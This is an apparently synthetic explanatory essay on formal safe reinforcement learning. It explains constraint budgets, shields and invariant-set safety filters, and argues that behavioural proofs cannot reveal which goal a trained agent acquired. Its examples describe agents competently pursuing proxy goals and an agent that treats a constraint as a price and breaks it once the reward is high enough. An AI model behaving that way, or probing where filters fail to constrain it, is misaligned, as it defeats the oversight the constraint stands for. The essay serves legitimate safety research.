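# Safety Guarantees on Behavior and the Goals a Trained Agent Acquires

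## What do "guarantee" and "goal" mean for a trained agent?

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that higher scores become more likely. Engineers use it for robots, for game-playing programs and as one stage in building language models. Formal safe reinforcement learning is the branch that proves mathematically that such a program's behavior will stay within stated limits. Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which the program stays skillful in new situations but uses that skill toward the wrong end. Whether the proofs protect against this failure depends on what "guarantee" and "goal" mean, and "goal" in particular has several meanings in the literature.

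### Training by trial and error

The agent is the program, and the environment is everything the program interacts with. A state is a description of the environment at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates these terms with a miniature game of Pac-Man. Each state consists of the positions and directions of Pac-Man, the ghost and the food, and the actions are the four directions plus "continue". The standard mathematical model of such a game is the Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

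A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and in current systems a neural network usually computes it. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action: in the Pac-Man example, +100 for collecting the food and −1 otherwise. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

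where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. At the start the agent acts more or less at random. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable, and over many repetitions the policy improves. The designers write the reward, but they do not write the policy. Nor does the reward usually remain as a working part of the finished agent: it is a signal that shaped the network, and the network can run without it.

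Safety requirements are normally specified separately from the goal. Goodall and colleagues describe the goal of the Pac-Man task as "collect the food" and the safety property as "avoid the ghost". A safety property is often expressed as a cost, another number that the agent incurs for unwanted events, with a budget that the expected total cost must not exceed. A Markov decision process with a cost and a budget is called a constrained Markov decision process.

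### Proofs and tests

A formal guarantee is a conclusion that someone has proved from stated assumptions. Goodall and colleagues write the safe learning problem as the search for an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that $\pi^* \models \varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the safety requirement in a formal language and $\models$ means "satisfies". (Requirements differ a good deal in strength, from "never" to "rarely" to "not too much on average".)

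If an engineer instead tests the Pac-Man agent by running it a thousand times, and it never touches the ghost, that is decent evidence that its failure rate is below 0.3%. An agent that failed in 0.3% of games would still pass the test about 5% of the time. The evidence applies only to games drawn in the same way as the thousand.

A proof can rule out collisions without a sample of games. It might assume that the ghost moves at most one square per turn and that the agent reads the ghost's position exactly, and show that no sequence of moves allowed by those assumptions ends in a collision. The conclusion covers even games that nobody has run, as long as the assumptions hold. If the real ghost can move two squares per turn, the proof is still valid but does not apply.

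### Three things called a goal

One small network shows how far the meanings of "goal" can diverge. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained it to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right of a randomly generated maze.

In one usage, a goal is a reward function. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as synonyms, so a goal assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. In this sense, the goal used in training was "reach the cheese", because reaching the cheese earned the reward. This is a fact about the training set-up and would be true whatever the network had learned.

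"Goal" can also mean the reward function that best fits what the agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing mental states to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behavior. The measure starts with a candidate utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of utility an agent could achieve, the paper constructs the most random policy that achieves it. The score is how much better the most accurate of these policies predicts the observed behavior than a random guess does. For example, suppose a mouse must go left or right to reach cheese. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

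The maze network's behavior fits a pair of goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the upper right corner, better than it fits "reach the cheese" alone, and the layout of the maze helps determine which one prevails. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, moved the cheese elsewhere and found that the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted which with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

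In the remaining usage, a goal is an objective that the network represents internally. Mini and colleagues examined a layer of the maze network with 128 channels (grids of numbers that correspond roughly to the map of the maze) and found that 11 of them track the position of the cheese. When they set a single number in one channel to a high value, out of the layer's 32,768 numbers, the network often headed for the matching spot in the maze. This gave them only partial control, since moving the real cheese still worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too. The network therefore represents the cheese's location in a way that affects its movements, but in many mazes it still walks past the cheese to an empty corner.

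An agent's "acquired goal" can mean either the goal that best explains its behavior across situations or the goal that its internal workings represent. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Do trained networks have goals at all?

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a desire, and this disagreement extends to software. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires as representations of a target state, or rankings of such states, and finds good reasons to attribute them to many AI systems. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them makes good sense of what it does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) raises the concern that some versions of this view would attribute desires to a thermometer. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give a thermometer a score of zero, as it does any system that cannot influence the outcome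 in question, because a thermometer does not change the temperature. A thermostat does change the temperature, so it would presumably score above zero.

The better argument for talking about goals is that it helps predict behavior. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to walk through mazes to an object of a particular color and shape. Some were trained on one object and then on a second. Afterwards they offered each agent pairs of objects, including many it had never seen, and counted how often it reached each one first. Training did not require the choices among unfamiliar objects to be consistent, but they were. A single score per object, fitted on some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. These are toy mazes with 24 possible objects, but agents that chose erratically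 would not have produced that figure.

There is also evidence from inside networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to plan with, but the researchers could decode from its internal activity which way it would later push a box off each square, and altering that activity changed what it later did. This is strong evidence that the agent plans, but identifying its plan does not establish what outcome it would count as success.

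Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections is that the same behavior fits goals of different granularity. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Another is that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any internal representation of cheese. They also point out that different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance.

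That last experiment shows less than it might seem to, because using a classifier to read goals off the weights of many unrelated networks is much harder than tracing one quantity through one network, which Mini and colleagues did with some success. The granularity objection is more serious, and it arises in practice. Langosco and colleagues had an agent in a platform game that ran to the right-hand end of every level, and they could not tell at first whether its goal was to move right or to reach the wall there. Further experiments favored "move right". Such experiments can separate any two candidate goals that call for different behavior in some situation the researcher can build, but there is always a finer distinction left to test.

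Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent that keeps failing at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal. They placed a language model in a grid with an exit to reach and a key that opened nothing. The model reached the exit in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its wasted moves went toward the key. It may have had a weak goal of collecting keys, or the key may have distracted it, and these results don't show which.

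So there is seldom one precise fact about what a network's goal is. A goal is still useful as a summary that predicts the network's behavior in untested situations, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to that practical use.

### Goal misgeneralization and its neighbors

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations, even though its training reward was correct. A proxy goal requires nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior elsewhere.

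*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training, a partner visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a partner that used a wrong order. The agent followed that one too, skillfully avoiding obstacles while its reward became more and more negative. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent could only earn it by visiting the spheres in the right order.

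An agent that is merely incompetent behaves differently. When the same researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. It also did less damage, because an idle or random agent in this world usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, well above what an agent gets by skillfully following the wrong partner.

A wrong reward function is a different problem. If the designers had rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner, following a bad partner would have been what they asked for, and the mistake would have been theirs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification and notes that it can occur together with goal misgeneralization in one system.

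Misspecified rewards, incompetence and goal misgeneralization also need different remedies. Designers can rewrite a bad reward, and they can often reduce incompetence with better perception or a better model of the world. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that these same improvements may make goal misgeneralization worse, because an agent that plans with a skewed internal estimate of reward will then plan more competently toward the wrong goal. Making the reward precise by giving it formal semantics helps against misspecification but does not cure goal misgeneralization, which by definition begins with a correct reward. Goodall and colleagues nevertheless list goal misgeneralization among the problems that such rewards avoid.

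The published definitions vary in detail. For Langosco and colleagues, a policy misgeneralizes in this sense if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behavior there is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is pursuing none. They leave "low" undefined, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, since otherwise it fails for lack of ability. They also state that their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue it, so one can accept the definition without taking a side in the philosophical dispute.

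Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a distinguishing situation as one in which some behavior that is best for the proxy goal is less than optimal for the intended goal. In every other situation, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also does as well as possible on the intended goal, so training on reward from those situations can't correct it.

### A robot in a corridor

This invented example has both a safety guarantee and a proxy goal. A robot starts at cell 4 of a corridor with seven cells, numbered 1 to 7. Each action moves it one cell left or right. Cell 1 is a stairwell, and the constraint is that the robot must never enter it. The designers want the robot to reach a parcel, and they reward it in training only for doing so. In training, the parcel always lies at cell 7, beside a red door. The intended goal is "reach the parcel", and the proxy goal is "reach the red door".

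The certified set and the training distribution are easy to confuse. The certified set contains the states for which someone has proved the guarantee, given the assumed sensing and the assumed dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state). The training distribution consists of the situations the agent met in training, with their frequencies. In the corridor, suppose a proof about the stairwell covers all 36 combinations in which the robot and the parcel are each somewhere in cells 2 to 7, with the door left where it is. Training can have included at most six of these, the ones with the parcel at cell 7. The proof extends to the other 30 because it rests on how the robot moves, which doesn't depend on where the parcel lies. The robot's policy has no comparable basis in those 30 combinations, since no reward from them ever shaped it.

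## What exactly does a safe reinforcement learning guarantee promise?

The corridor proof rules out every entry into the stairwell, but many published guarantees are weaker. Some limit how much an agent violates its constraint on average, and others limit the probability of any violation. Guarantees also differ in which policy they cover. Training produces the task policy. A safety filter may then check each action the task policy proposes and replace any it cannot certify. The executed policy is the behavior that reaches the environment after these replacements, and the strongest guarantees cover only this policy.

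### Budgets on expected cost

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count a budget on expected cost among the most popular formulations. In a constrained Markov decision process with cost function $c$ and budget $\xi$, the agent must maximize its reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \xi,$$

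where $H$ is the last step of an episode (one run of the task) and $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs.

Suppose each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, all other steps have a cost of 0, and there is no discounting. A budget of 0.1 then allows one unsafe step in one episode out of ten. It also allows ten unsafe steps in one episode out of a hundred, because the budget limits only the average. Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an unsafe state at step 200 adds only about 0.13 to the cost, so a policy could enter one then in almost three episodes out of four and stay within budget.

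The usual way to meet a budget is to subtract the cost, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the reward. The training algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy exceeds the budget and lowers it when the policy is under budget. This requires no model of the environment, which Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, see as the main advantage of such methods. The drawback is that the agent learns about unsafe states by visiting them.

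The budget may also hold only at the end of training, or not even then. In the overview by Wachi and colleagues, several widely used algorithms, including Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), have no theoretical safety guarantee, and others have one only after convergence. Only one of the algorithms that learn to meet such a budget by interacting with the environment has a guarantee that also covers training.

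When there is a guarantee, it applies to an average over episodes and assumes that starting states and transitions have the same probabilities as in training. No filter overrides the agent's actions, so the task policy and the executed policy are the same.

### Limits on the probability of a violation

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy $(1-\delta)$-safe if

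$$\mathbb{P}\left(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t = 0, \dots, T \mid \pi\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, at least nine episodes out of ten must be free of violations from start to finish, but the constraint doesn't limit violations in the tenth. A budget instead limits the average number of unsafe steps per episode. A policy that spends every tenth episode entirely in unsafe states is 0.9-safe, but if an episode has 100 steps, that policy averages ten unsafe steps per episode, a hundred times the budget of 0.1.

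In the other direction there is a useful inequality:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

So a policy that meets an undiscounted budget of 0.1 expected unsafe steps per episode has at most a 10% chance of any violation in an episode. Budgets have to be this tight to be informative. Chen and colleagues express the budget as the expected share of steps that are safe, and for 100-step episodes and $\delta = 0.1$ the required share is 99.9%. A policy that takes one unsafe step in every episode would still meet a 99% requirement.

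A tight budget reduces reward because it excludes some policies that are $(1-\delta)$-safe, so Chen and colleagues train on the probability of a safe episode directly. They derive a formula for how this probability changes with the policy's parameters, and then adjust a penalty weight much as the budget methods do. Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, and they prove that the average of their safety probabilities is at least $1 - \delta$ in the long run. A sequence that alternated between policies that are safe in 100% and in 80% of episodes would satisfy the theorem for $\delta = 0.1$, so an engineer who deploys the last policy can't conclude from it that this policy is 0.9-safe. The proof also assumes that the algorithm nearly solves a full optimization problem between penalty adjustments, but in the experiments it took a single step.

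If $\delta$ is zero, the constraint must hold with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues report that when such a constraint applies at every step, algorithms for it typically aim to guarantee safety during training as well as afterwards. Trial and error alone cannot provide that guarantee, because the agent would have to know which actions are unsafe before trying them. That knowledge usually comes from a model.

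### Shields computed from a finite model

A shield is a safety filter that a program computes from a finite model of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a software library for building shields. The designers first write down a simplified Markov decision process that keeps only the features relevant to safety. For the corridor, the robot's cell is enough, so the model needs seven states and the parcel drops out of it. A model checker (a program that computes the probabilities of events in such a model) then assigns a risk to each action in each state:

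$$\text{risk}(s, a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ that any policy could achieve. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. It can do this before the agent chooses, by offering only the permitted actions, or afterwards, by replacing a forbidden choice. In some states no action meets the threshold, and there the shield falls back on the least risky ones.

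The guarantee depends on the model being right about everything that matters for safety. If the designers don't trust their probabilities for how other agents will behave, they can have the model checker treat those agents as opponents and compute worst-case risks. They must also supply a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. If a faulty sensor places the robot in cell 3 when it is in cell 2, the shield looks up the risks for the wrong cell.

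The threshold limits the risk of each action, not the risk of a whole episode. An action's risk is calculated on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield doesn't force it to. Suppose a shortcut leads to a crash 5% of the time and otherwise returns the agent to where it was. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits the shortcut every time, and after 20 attempts the probability of a crash is about 64%. This problem disappears if the threshold is zero and there is no limit on how far ahead the model checker looks, because every permitted action then leads to a state from which the agent can still avoid all unsafe states, and the shield continues to allow only such actions.

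*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapts shielding to cost budgets. In a small example from the paper, the best policy within a budget of 0.5 chooses with equal probability between a higher-cost action and a lower-cost one. A classic shield would block the higher-cost action, while PROSH's shield corrects the probabilities with which the agent chooses. It tracks the remaining budget, and when the agent's plan would exceed it, the shield shifts probability toward the action with the lowest estimated future cost.

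No model is needed, because a neural network learns those cost estimates from experience. The guarantee then depends on how accurate they are:

$$\text{expected cost} \le x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1 - \gamma_c},$$

where $x_0$ is the starting budget, which must be large enough for the estimated minimum cost, and $\Delta$ is the largest error of the estimates over all states and actions. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 already adds 2 to the bound, and in practice nobody knows the largest error. The authors tested the method on six simulated tasks with budgets of 5 or 10. It stayed within budget throughout training for two running robots. On a navigation task, they class every algorithm but one as unsafe, their own included, although its average cost stayed under the limit.

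### Filters that keep the system in an invariant set

Control engineers often want a constraint to hold at every moment of every episode. An agent must then avoid both the failure states and any state from which failure is inevitable. Suppose the floor of cell 2 in the corridor sloped so steeply that a robot there always slid into the stairwell. Cell 2 would not be a failure state, but a robot that entered it would be certain to reach one.

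A set of states $\Omega$ is controlled-invariant if every state in it has at least one action that is certain to keep the system in $\Omega$. If $\Omega$ contains no failure states, a system that starts in it and always takes such an action can never fail. The largest controlled-invariant set without failure states, $\Omega^*$, consists of cells 2 to 7 on a level floor and cells 3 to 7 with the slope.

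A filter built on such a set goes through the same steps each time the agent acts:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The filter works out every state that could follow, given the model and its margins of error.
3. If all of these states are in the certified set, the filter passes the action on unchanged.
4. Otherwise it substitutes an action that it can certify.

In cell 2 of the level corridor, the filter replaces "left" with "right", and it does nothing elsewhere. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of filter. Some replace an unsafe action with any certified one, such as braking, while others pick the certified action closest to the one the agent proposed. Other systems instead remove unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. They compared these methods on a pendulum and a small simulated aircraft, using five learning algorithms. All the methods kept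 the system safe, and simple replacement gave the best average performance.

Engineers have several ways to find a certified set and check actions against it. A control barrier function $h$ assigns a number to each state, with $h(s) \ge 0$ inside a known safe set. The filter permits only actions for which

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \alpha)\, h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

If $h$ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative. When $h$ is the distance to a cliff edge and $\alpha$ is 0.2, a robot ten meters away may move up to two meters closer in the next step, but a robot one meter away may move only 20 centimeters closer. The hard part is finding an $h$ for which some available action always satisfies the inequality.

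Reachability analysis computes the largest safe set directly. It starts from a safety margin $g(s)$, which is negative exactly in the failure states, and repeats the update

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min\left\{ g(s),\; \max_a \min_{s'} V_k(s') \right\}, \qquad V_0 = g,$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that action $a$ can lead to. $V_k(s)$ is the smallest margin that the agent will have to accept over the next $k$ steps if it acts as well as possible and everything uncertain goes against it. In a finite model the values eventually stop changing, and the states where they are non-negative make up $\Omega^*$. The computation becomes impractical for systems with more than about six continuous dimensions, according to Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

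Predictive filters avoid computing the whole set in advance. At each step they look for a backup plan that begins with the proposed action $a$:

$$a_0 = a, \qquad s_k \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, N, \qquad s_N \in \Omega_f,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of failure states and $\Omega_f$ is a set that the designers already know to be safe indefinitely, such as standing still. If a plan exists, the filter lets the action through. If none exists for the next proposal, the system can still follow the rest of the previous plan to safety.

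All these filters rely on similar assumptions, which Krasowski and colleagues describe. The model must be conformant, meaning it allows for everything the real system might do that matters for safety. The sensors must measure the full state to within a known error. The system must start in a certified state. Designers also often narrow the constraint. A self-driving car might have to avoid only collisions that would be its fault, since no filter can prevent another driver from hitting it while it is parked.

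### The theorem of Oh and colleagues

Engineers have long suspected that a filter makes an agent safer but worse at its task. Oh and colleagues prove that it need not. They require the system to avoid the failure states with probability 1. For a state $s$ in $\Omega^*$, let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions that are certain to keep the system in $\Omega^*$. A filter $\phi$ takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. It is perfect if, for every $s$ in $\Omega^*$,

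- $\phi(s, a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for every action $a$, and
- $\phi(s, a) = a$ for every $a$ in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$.

A perfect filter thus corrects every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone.

The filtered environment is the agent's environment with the filter treated as part of it. Its states are those in $\Omega^*$. When the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$, the next state follows the probabilities $P(\cdot \mid s, \phi(s, a))$ and the reward is $r(s, \phi(s, a))$. The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the filter, transition probabilities and rewards don't change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that every training episode starts in $\Omega^*$. It also assumes some technical conditions, such as that $\Omega^*$ is closed and not empty. The theorem has three conclusions.

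*Safe learning.* Whatever sequence of task policies a learning algorithm produces, and whichever algorithm it is, the filtered system never leaves $\Omega^*$.

*Convergence.* A learning algorithm that converges on Markov decision processes with fixed probabilities, discounting and bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.

*Optimality.* If a task policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the filtered environment, the executed policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails. In symbols, for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

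$$V_\phi^{\pi}(s) \ge V_\phi^*(s) - \varepsilon \;\; \text{for all } s \in \Omega^* \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; V^{\pi_{\text{exec}}}(s) \ge V_{\text{safe}}^*(s) - \varepsilon \;\; \text{for all } s \in \Omega^*,$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onward. $V_\phi^*$ is the highest value achievable in the filtered environment, and $V_{\text{safe}}^*$ is the highest value that any policy which never fails can achieve in the original one.

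The proof of safe learning is short. Each episode starts in $\Omega^*$, and whatever action the agent proposes, the filter returns one that keeps the system there. This argument doesn't depend on the reward or the learning algorithm, so it covers an untrained network that acts at random, a policy halfway through training, and a policy deliberately trained to drive into walls. The guarantee applies to the executed policy, whatever goal the task policy pursues.

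The filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the existing convergence proofs apply to it. The proofs' conditions must still hold; for example, the agent must explore enough.

For optimality, the filter must also leave safe actions unchanged. In each state, a perfect filter can return every safe action and no others, so choosing the best proposal in the filtered environment amounts to choosing the best safe action in the original. A filter that blocks some safe actions would still keep the system safe, but it might rule out the best policy. The optimality claim also requires the learning algorithm to produce a policy that is near-optimal from every state in $\Omega^*$, including any that training seldom reached.

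### Zero violations in a simulator

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. In the goal task, a small three-wheeled car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the circle task, it had to circle quickly along a line without crossing a wall. The car's sensors supplied 72 numbers per step in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for exact reachability analysis. The researchers therefore trained a neural network as a fallback controller, along with an estimate of how safe each state is, and built two filters from them.

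The rollout filter simulates the car taking the proposed action and then handing control to the fallback driver. It permits the action if the car stops safely within 100 steps. The value filter relies only on the network's safety estimate, which may be wrong. Each method ran five times, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

The runs with the rollout filter had no violations in a total of 1.25 million steps. The value filter let some through, but fewer than occurred with CPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), the two comparison methods. SAC is a standard learning algorithm that had no explicit constraint here, but its episodes ended at the first violation. CPO had the most violations on the goal task, and SAC had the most on the circle task.

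The safety filters did not reduce performance. On the goal task, both filtered agents ended with about the same reward as unfiltered SAC, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout filter learned faster and earned clearly more reward than all the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept it from wasting experience on crashes, which are common when a car practices driving fast near a wall.

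These results fit the theorem but do not test all of it. The rollout filter isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, because it can reject a safe action when the fallback driver cannot stop in time. The count of zero also covers only the task policy's training. It excludes the fallback driver's 2 million steps of trial and error in simulation, which presumably included many collisions. Both the car and the filter's forecasts were simulated, so the forecasts had little chance of being wrong. A physical robot would be a much harder test of the assumption that the model is correct.

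### The families compared

| Family | Promise | Main assumptions | What the guarantee describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost budget | Average cost per episode is at most $\xi$; single episodes can exceed it | Same starting states and dynamics as in training; usually convergence | The task policy, averaged over episodes |
| Probability limit | At least a share $1-\delta$ of episodes has no violation | Same starting states and dynamics as in training; near-exact optimization | In Chen and colleagues' theorem, an average over the policies that training produces |
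| Shield from a finite model | Each permitted action has a risk of at most $\delta$; no violations if $\delta = 0$ and the horizon is unlimited | Correct finite model; correct translation of observations; a start where a permitted action exists | The executed policy |
| Budget shield with learned costs | Expected cost is at most the budget plus an error term | Accurate cost estimates; a sufficient starting budget | The executed policy, averaged over episodes |
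| Invariant-set filter | No violation in any episode | Model that covers all relevant behavior; full state known within a set error; start in the certified set | The executed policy, for any task policy |

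## Can a proof about behavior show what the agent is pursuing?

An invariant-set filter keeps the corridor robot out of the stairwell whatever its task policy proposes. The guarantee is strong for that reason, and for the same reason it carries no information about the robot's goal. The argument runs as follows:

1. A filter's guarantee holds for every task policy, so it holds whichever goal the agent acquired.
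2. A proof that one particular policy meets a constraint without a filter excludes only those goals whose pursuit would violate the constraint.
3. Several of the remaining goals may call for the same behavior in training as the intended goal does.

If this is right, an agent can meet a proven constraint in every situation, earn full reward in training, and still pursue a proxy goal. How many goals remain possible depends on the constraint and on how varied the training was.

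### A guarantee that fits every goal

Oh and colleagues present their theorem as separating safety from performance. This is convenient for engineers, but it also makes the guarantee equally compatible with every goal.

If a robot has acquired the goal of reaching the stairwell, it walks to cell 2 and proposes "left", and the filter substitutes "right". From cell 3 it walks back to cell 2 and proposes "left" again. It will shuttle between the two cells for as long as it runs, and the proof will hold throughout.

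In terms of probability, let $S$ be the event that the executed policy never enters the stairwell. With a working filter, $P(S \mid G) = 1$ for every goal $G$, so for any two goals

$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid S)}{P(G_2 \mid S)} = \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}.$$

Someone who learns that the guarantee holds should think the same about the robot's goal as before. (The filter's log of corrections is another matter. It would show a correction at every second step for this robot, which is good evidence about the task policy. But the log is an observation, and the guarantee would hold whatever the log contained.)

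Suppose the engineers remove the filter and check the trained policy itself in all 36 combinations of robot and parcel positions. If it never moves left from cell 2, they have proved that this policy never enters the stairwell, and they can rule out that it competently pursues the stairwell. This tells them only a little about its goal. If the robot can also stay where it is, so that it can stop on arrival, it has two safe actions in cell 2, two in cell 7 and three in every other cell. That gives $2^{12} \times 3^{24}$, or about 1.2 quadrillion, deterministic policies that never enter the stairwell. Most of them are aimless, so there are far fewer plausible goals than policies, but still more than one.

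The engineers could also try to prove that the robot reaches the parcel from all 36 states, which would rule out the red door as its goal. But that would be a proof of success at the task, and any such proof requires first writing down the intended outcome for every state, while designers often train an agent because they cannot specify those outcomes.

### Two goals in the corridor

In each of the 36 states, a robot that pursues the parcel walks toward it and stops there. A robot that pursues the red door walks right and stops at cell 7.

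| Robot's position | Number of states | "Go to the parcel" | "Go to the red door" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the parcel | 15 | Right | Right |
| At the parcel, in cell 7 | 1 | Stay | Stay |
| At the parcel, in cells 2 to 6 | 5 | Stay | Right |
| Right of the parcel, in cells 3 to 6 | 10 | Left | Right |
| Right of the parcel, in cell 7 | 5 | Left | Stay |

The policies for the two goals choose the same action in 16 states and different actions in 20. Neither policy moves left from cell 2, so both satisfy the constraint in all 36 states. A filter would never correct either policy, so its log would not help tell them apart.

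In training, a robot that walks straight from cell 4 to the parcel at cell 7 passes through four states, and the goals require the same action in all four. If it wanders into cells 2 and 3 while exploring, it visits two more states, where the goals also require the same action. The reward is correct and the robot earns all of it, but no reward it could receive in these states favors the parcel over the door. About 21 trillion of the safe policies take the intended action in all four training states.

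Now someone leaves the parcel at cell 2. The door-seeking robot walks from cell 4 to cell 7 and stops, as smoothly as it did in training, while the parcel stays where it was. This is goal misgeneralization, and the robot never leaves the certified set. All the proof's assumptions hold, since the floor is level, the sensors work, and the robot moves one cell at a time.

The failure can also be hard to notice. If the robot picks up the parcel whenever it enters the parcel's cell, it still collects parcels at cells 5 and 6 when it begins from its usual start, because it passes through those cells on its way to the door. Only a parcel at cell 2 or 3 would reveal the failure.

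### A constraint or a price

The two goals in the corridor differ in what the robot seeks, but goals can also differ in how an agent treats the constraint itself. Suppose a safe route has a reward of 8 and a forbidden route has a reward of 10. One agent never takes a forbidden route, whatever the reward. Another treats a violation as a loss of 3, so the forbidden route is worth $10 - 3 = 7$ to it and it also takes the safe route. The two agents behave identically until the forbidden route's reward exceeds 11. At 12, the forbidden route is worth 9 to the second agent, so it violates the constraint.

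Training under a budget usually works with a price: the penalty weight $\lambda$, also called a Lagrange multiplier, in the combined reward $r - \lambda c$. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of cost budgets partly to a simple identity. If rewards and costs have the same discount factor,

$$V_{r - \lambda c}^{\pi} = V_r^{\pi} - \lambda V_c^{\pi},$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted total under policy $\pi$. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore handle the constraint as part of the reward. With $\lambda = 3$, the combined reward describes exactly the agent that treats a violation as a loss of 3.

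In this example, any $\lambda$ above 2 makes the safe route better. An algorithm that starts at zero and raises $\lambda$ until the violations stop might end at 2.1. An agent that had acquired the combined reward as its goal would then switch to the forbidden route as soon as that route's reward, before the penalty, exceeded 10.1. A violation budget above zero makes the trade between violations and reward explicit. If the agent may violate the constraint in one run out of ten, the best policy uses that full allowance and gets an average reward of 8.2. The multiplier $\lambda$ settles at 2, where the two routes are equally good.

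The multiplier, like the reward, is part of the training procedure, so the trained network may not contain a penalty that it weighs against reward. If the forbidden route's reward were 12, the network might take that route, or it might keep taking the safe one out of a habit that no reward affects. Training with rewards of 8 and 10 is consistent with both possibilities, and so is a proof that the agent takes the safe route at those rewards. If a filter blocks the forbidden route, the agent's executed behavior would be the same in both cases, whatever the reward.

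### Inferring a reward from behavior

Suppose an observer knows the agent's whole policy, which is much more than knowing that a constraint holds. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function an agent is maximizing from its behavior. Researchers in this field usually think of the agent as a human expert, but the mathematics applies equally to a trained network.

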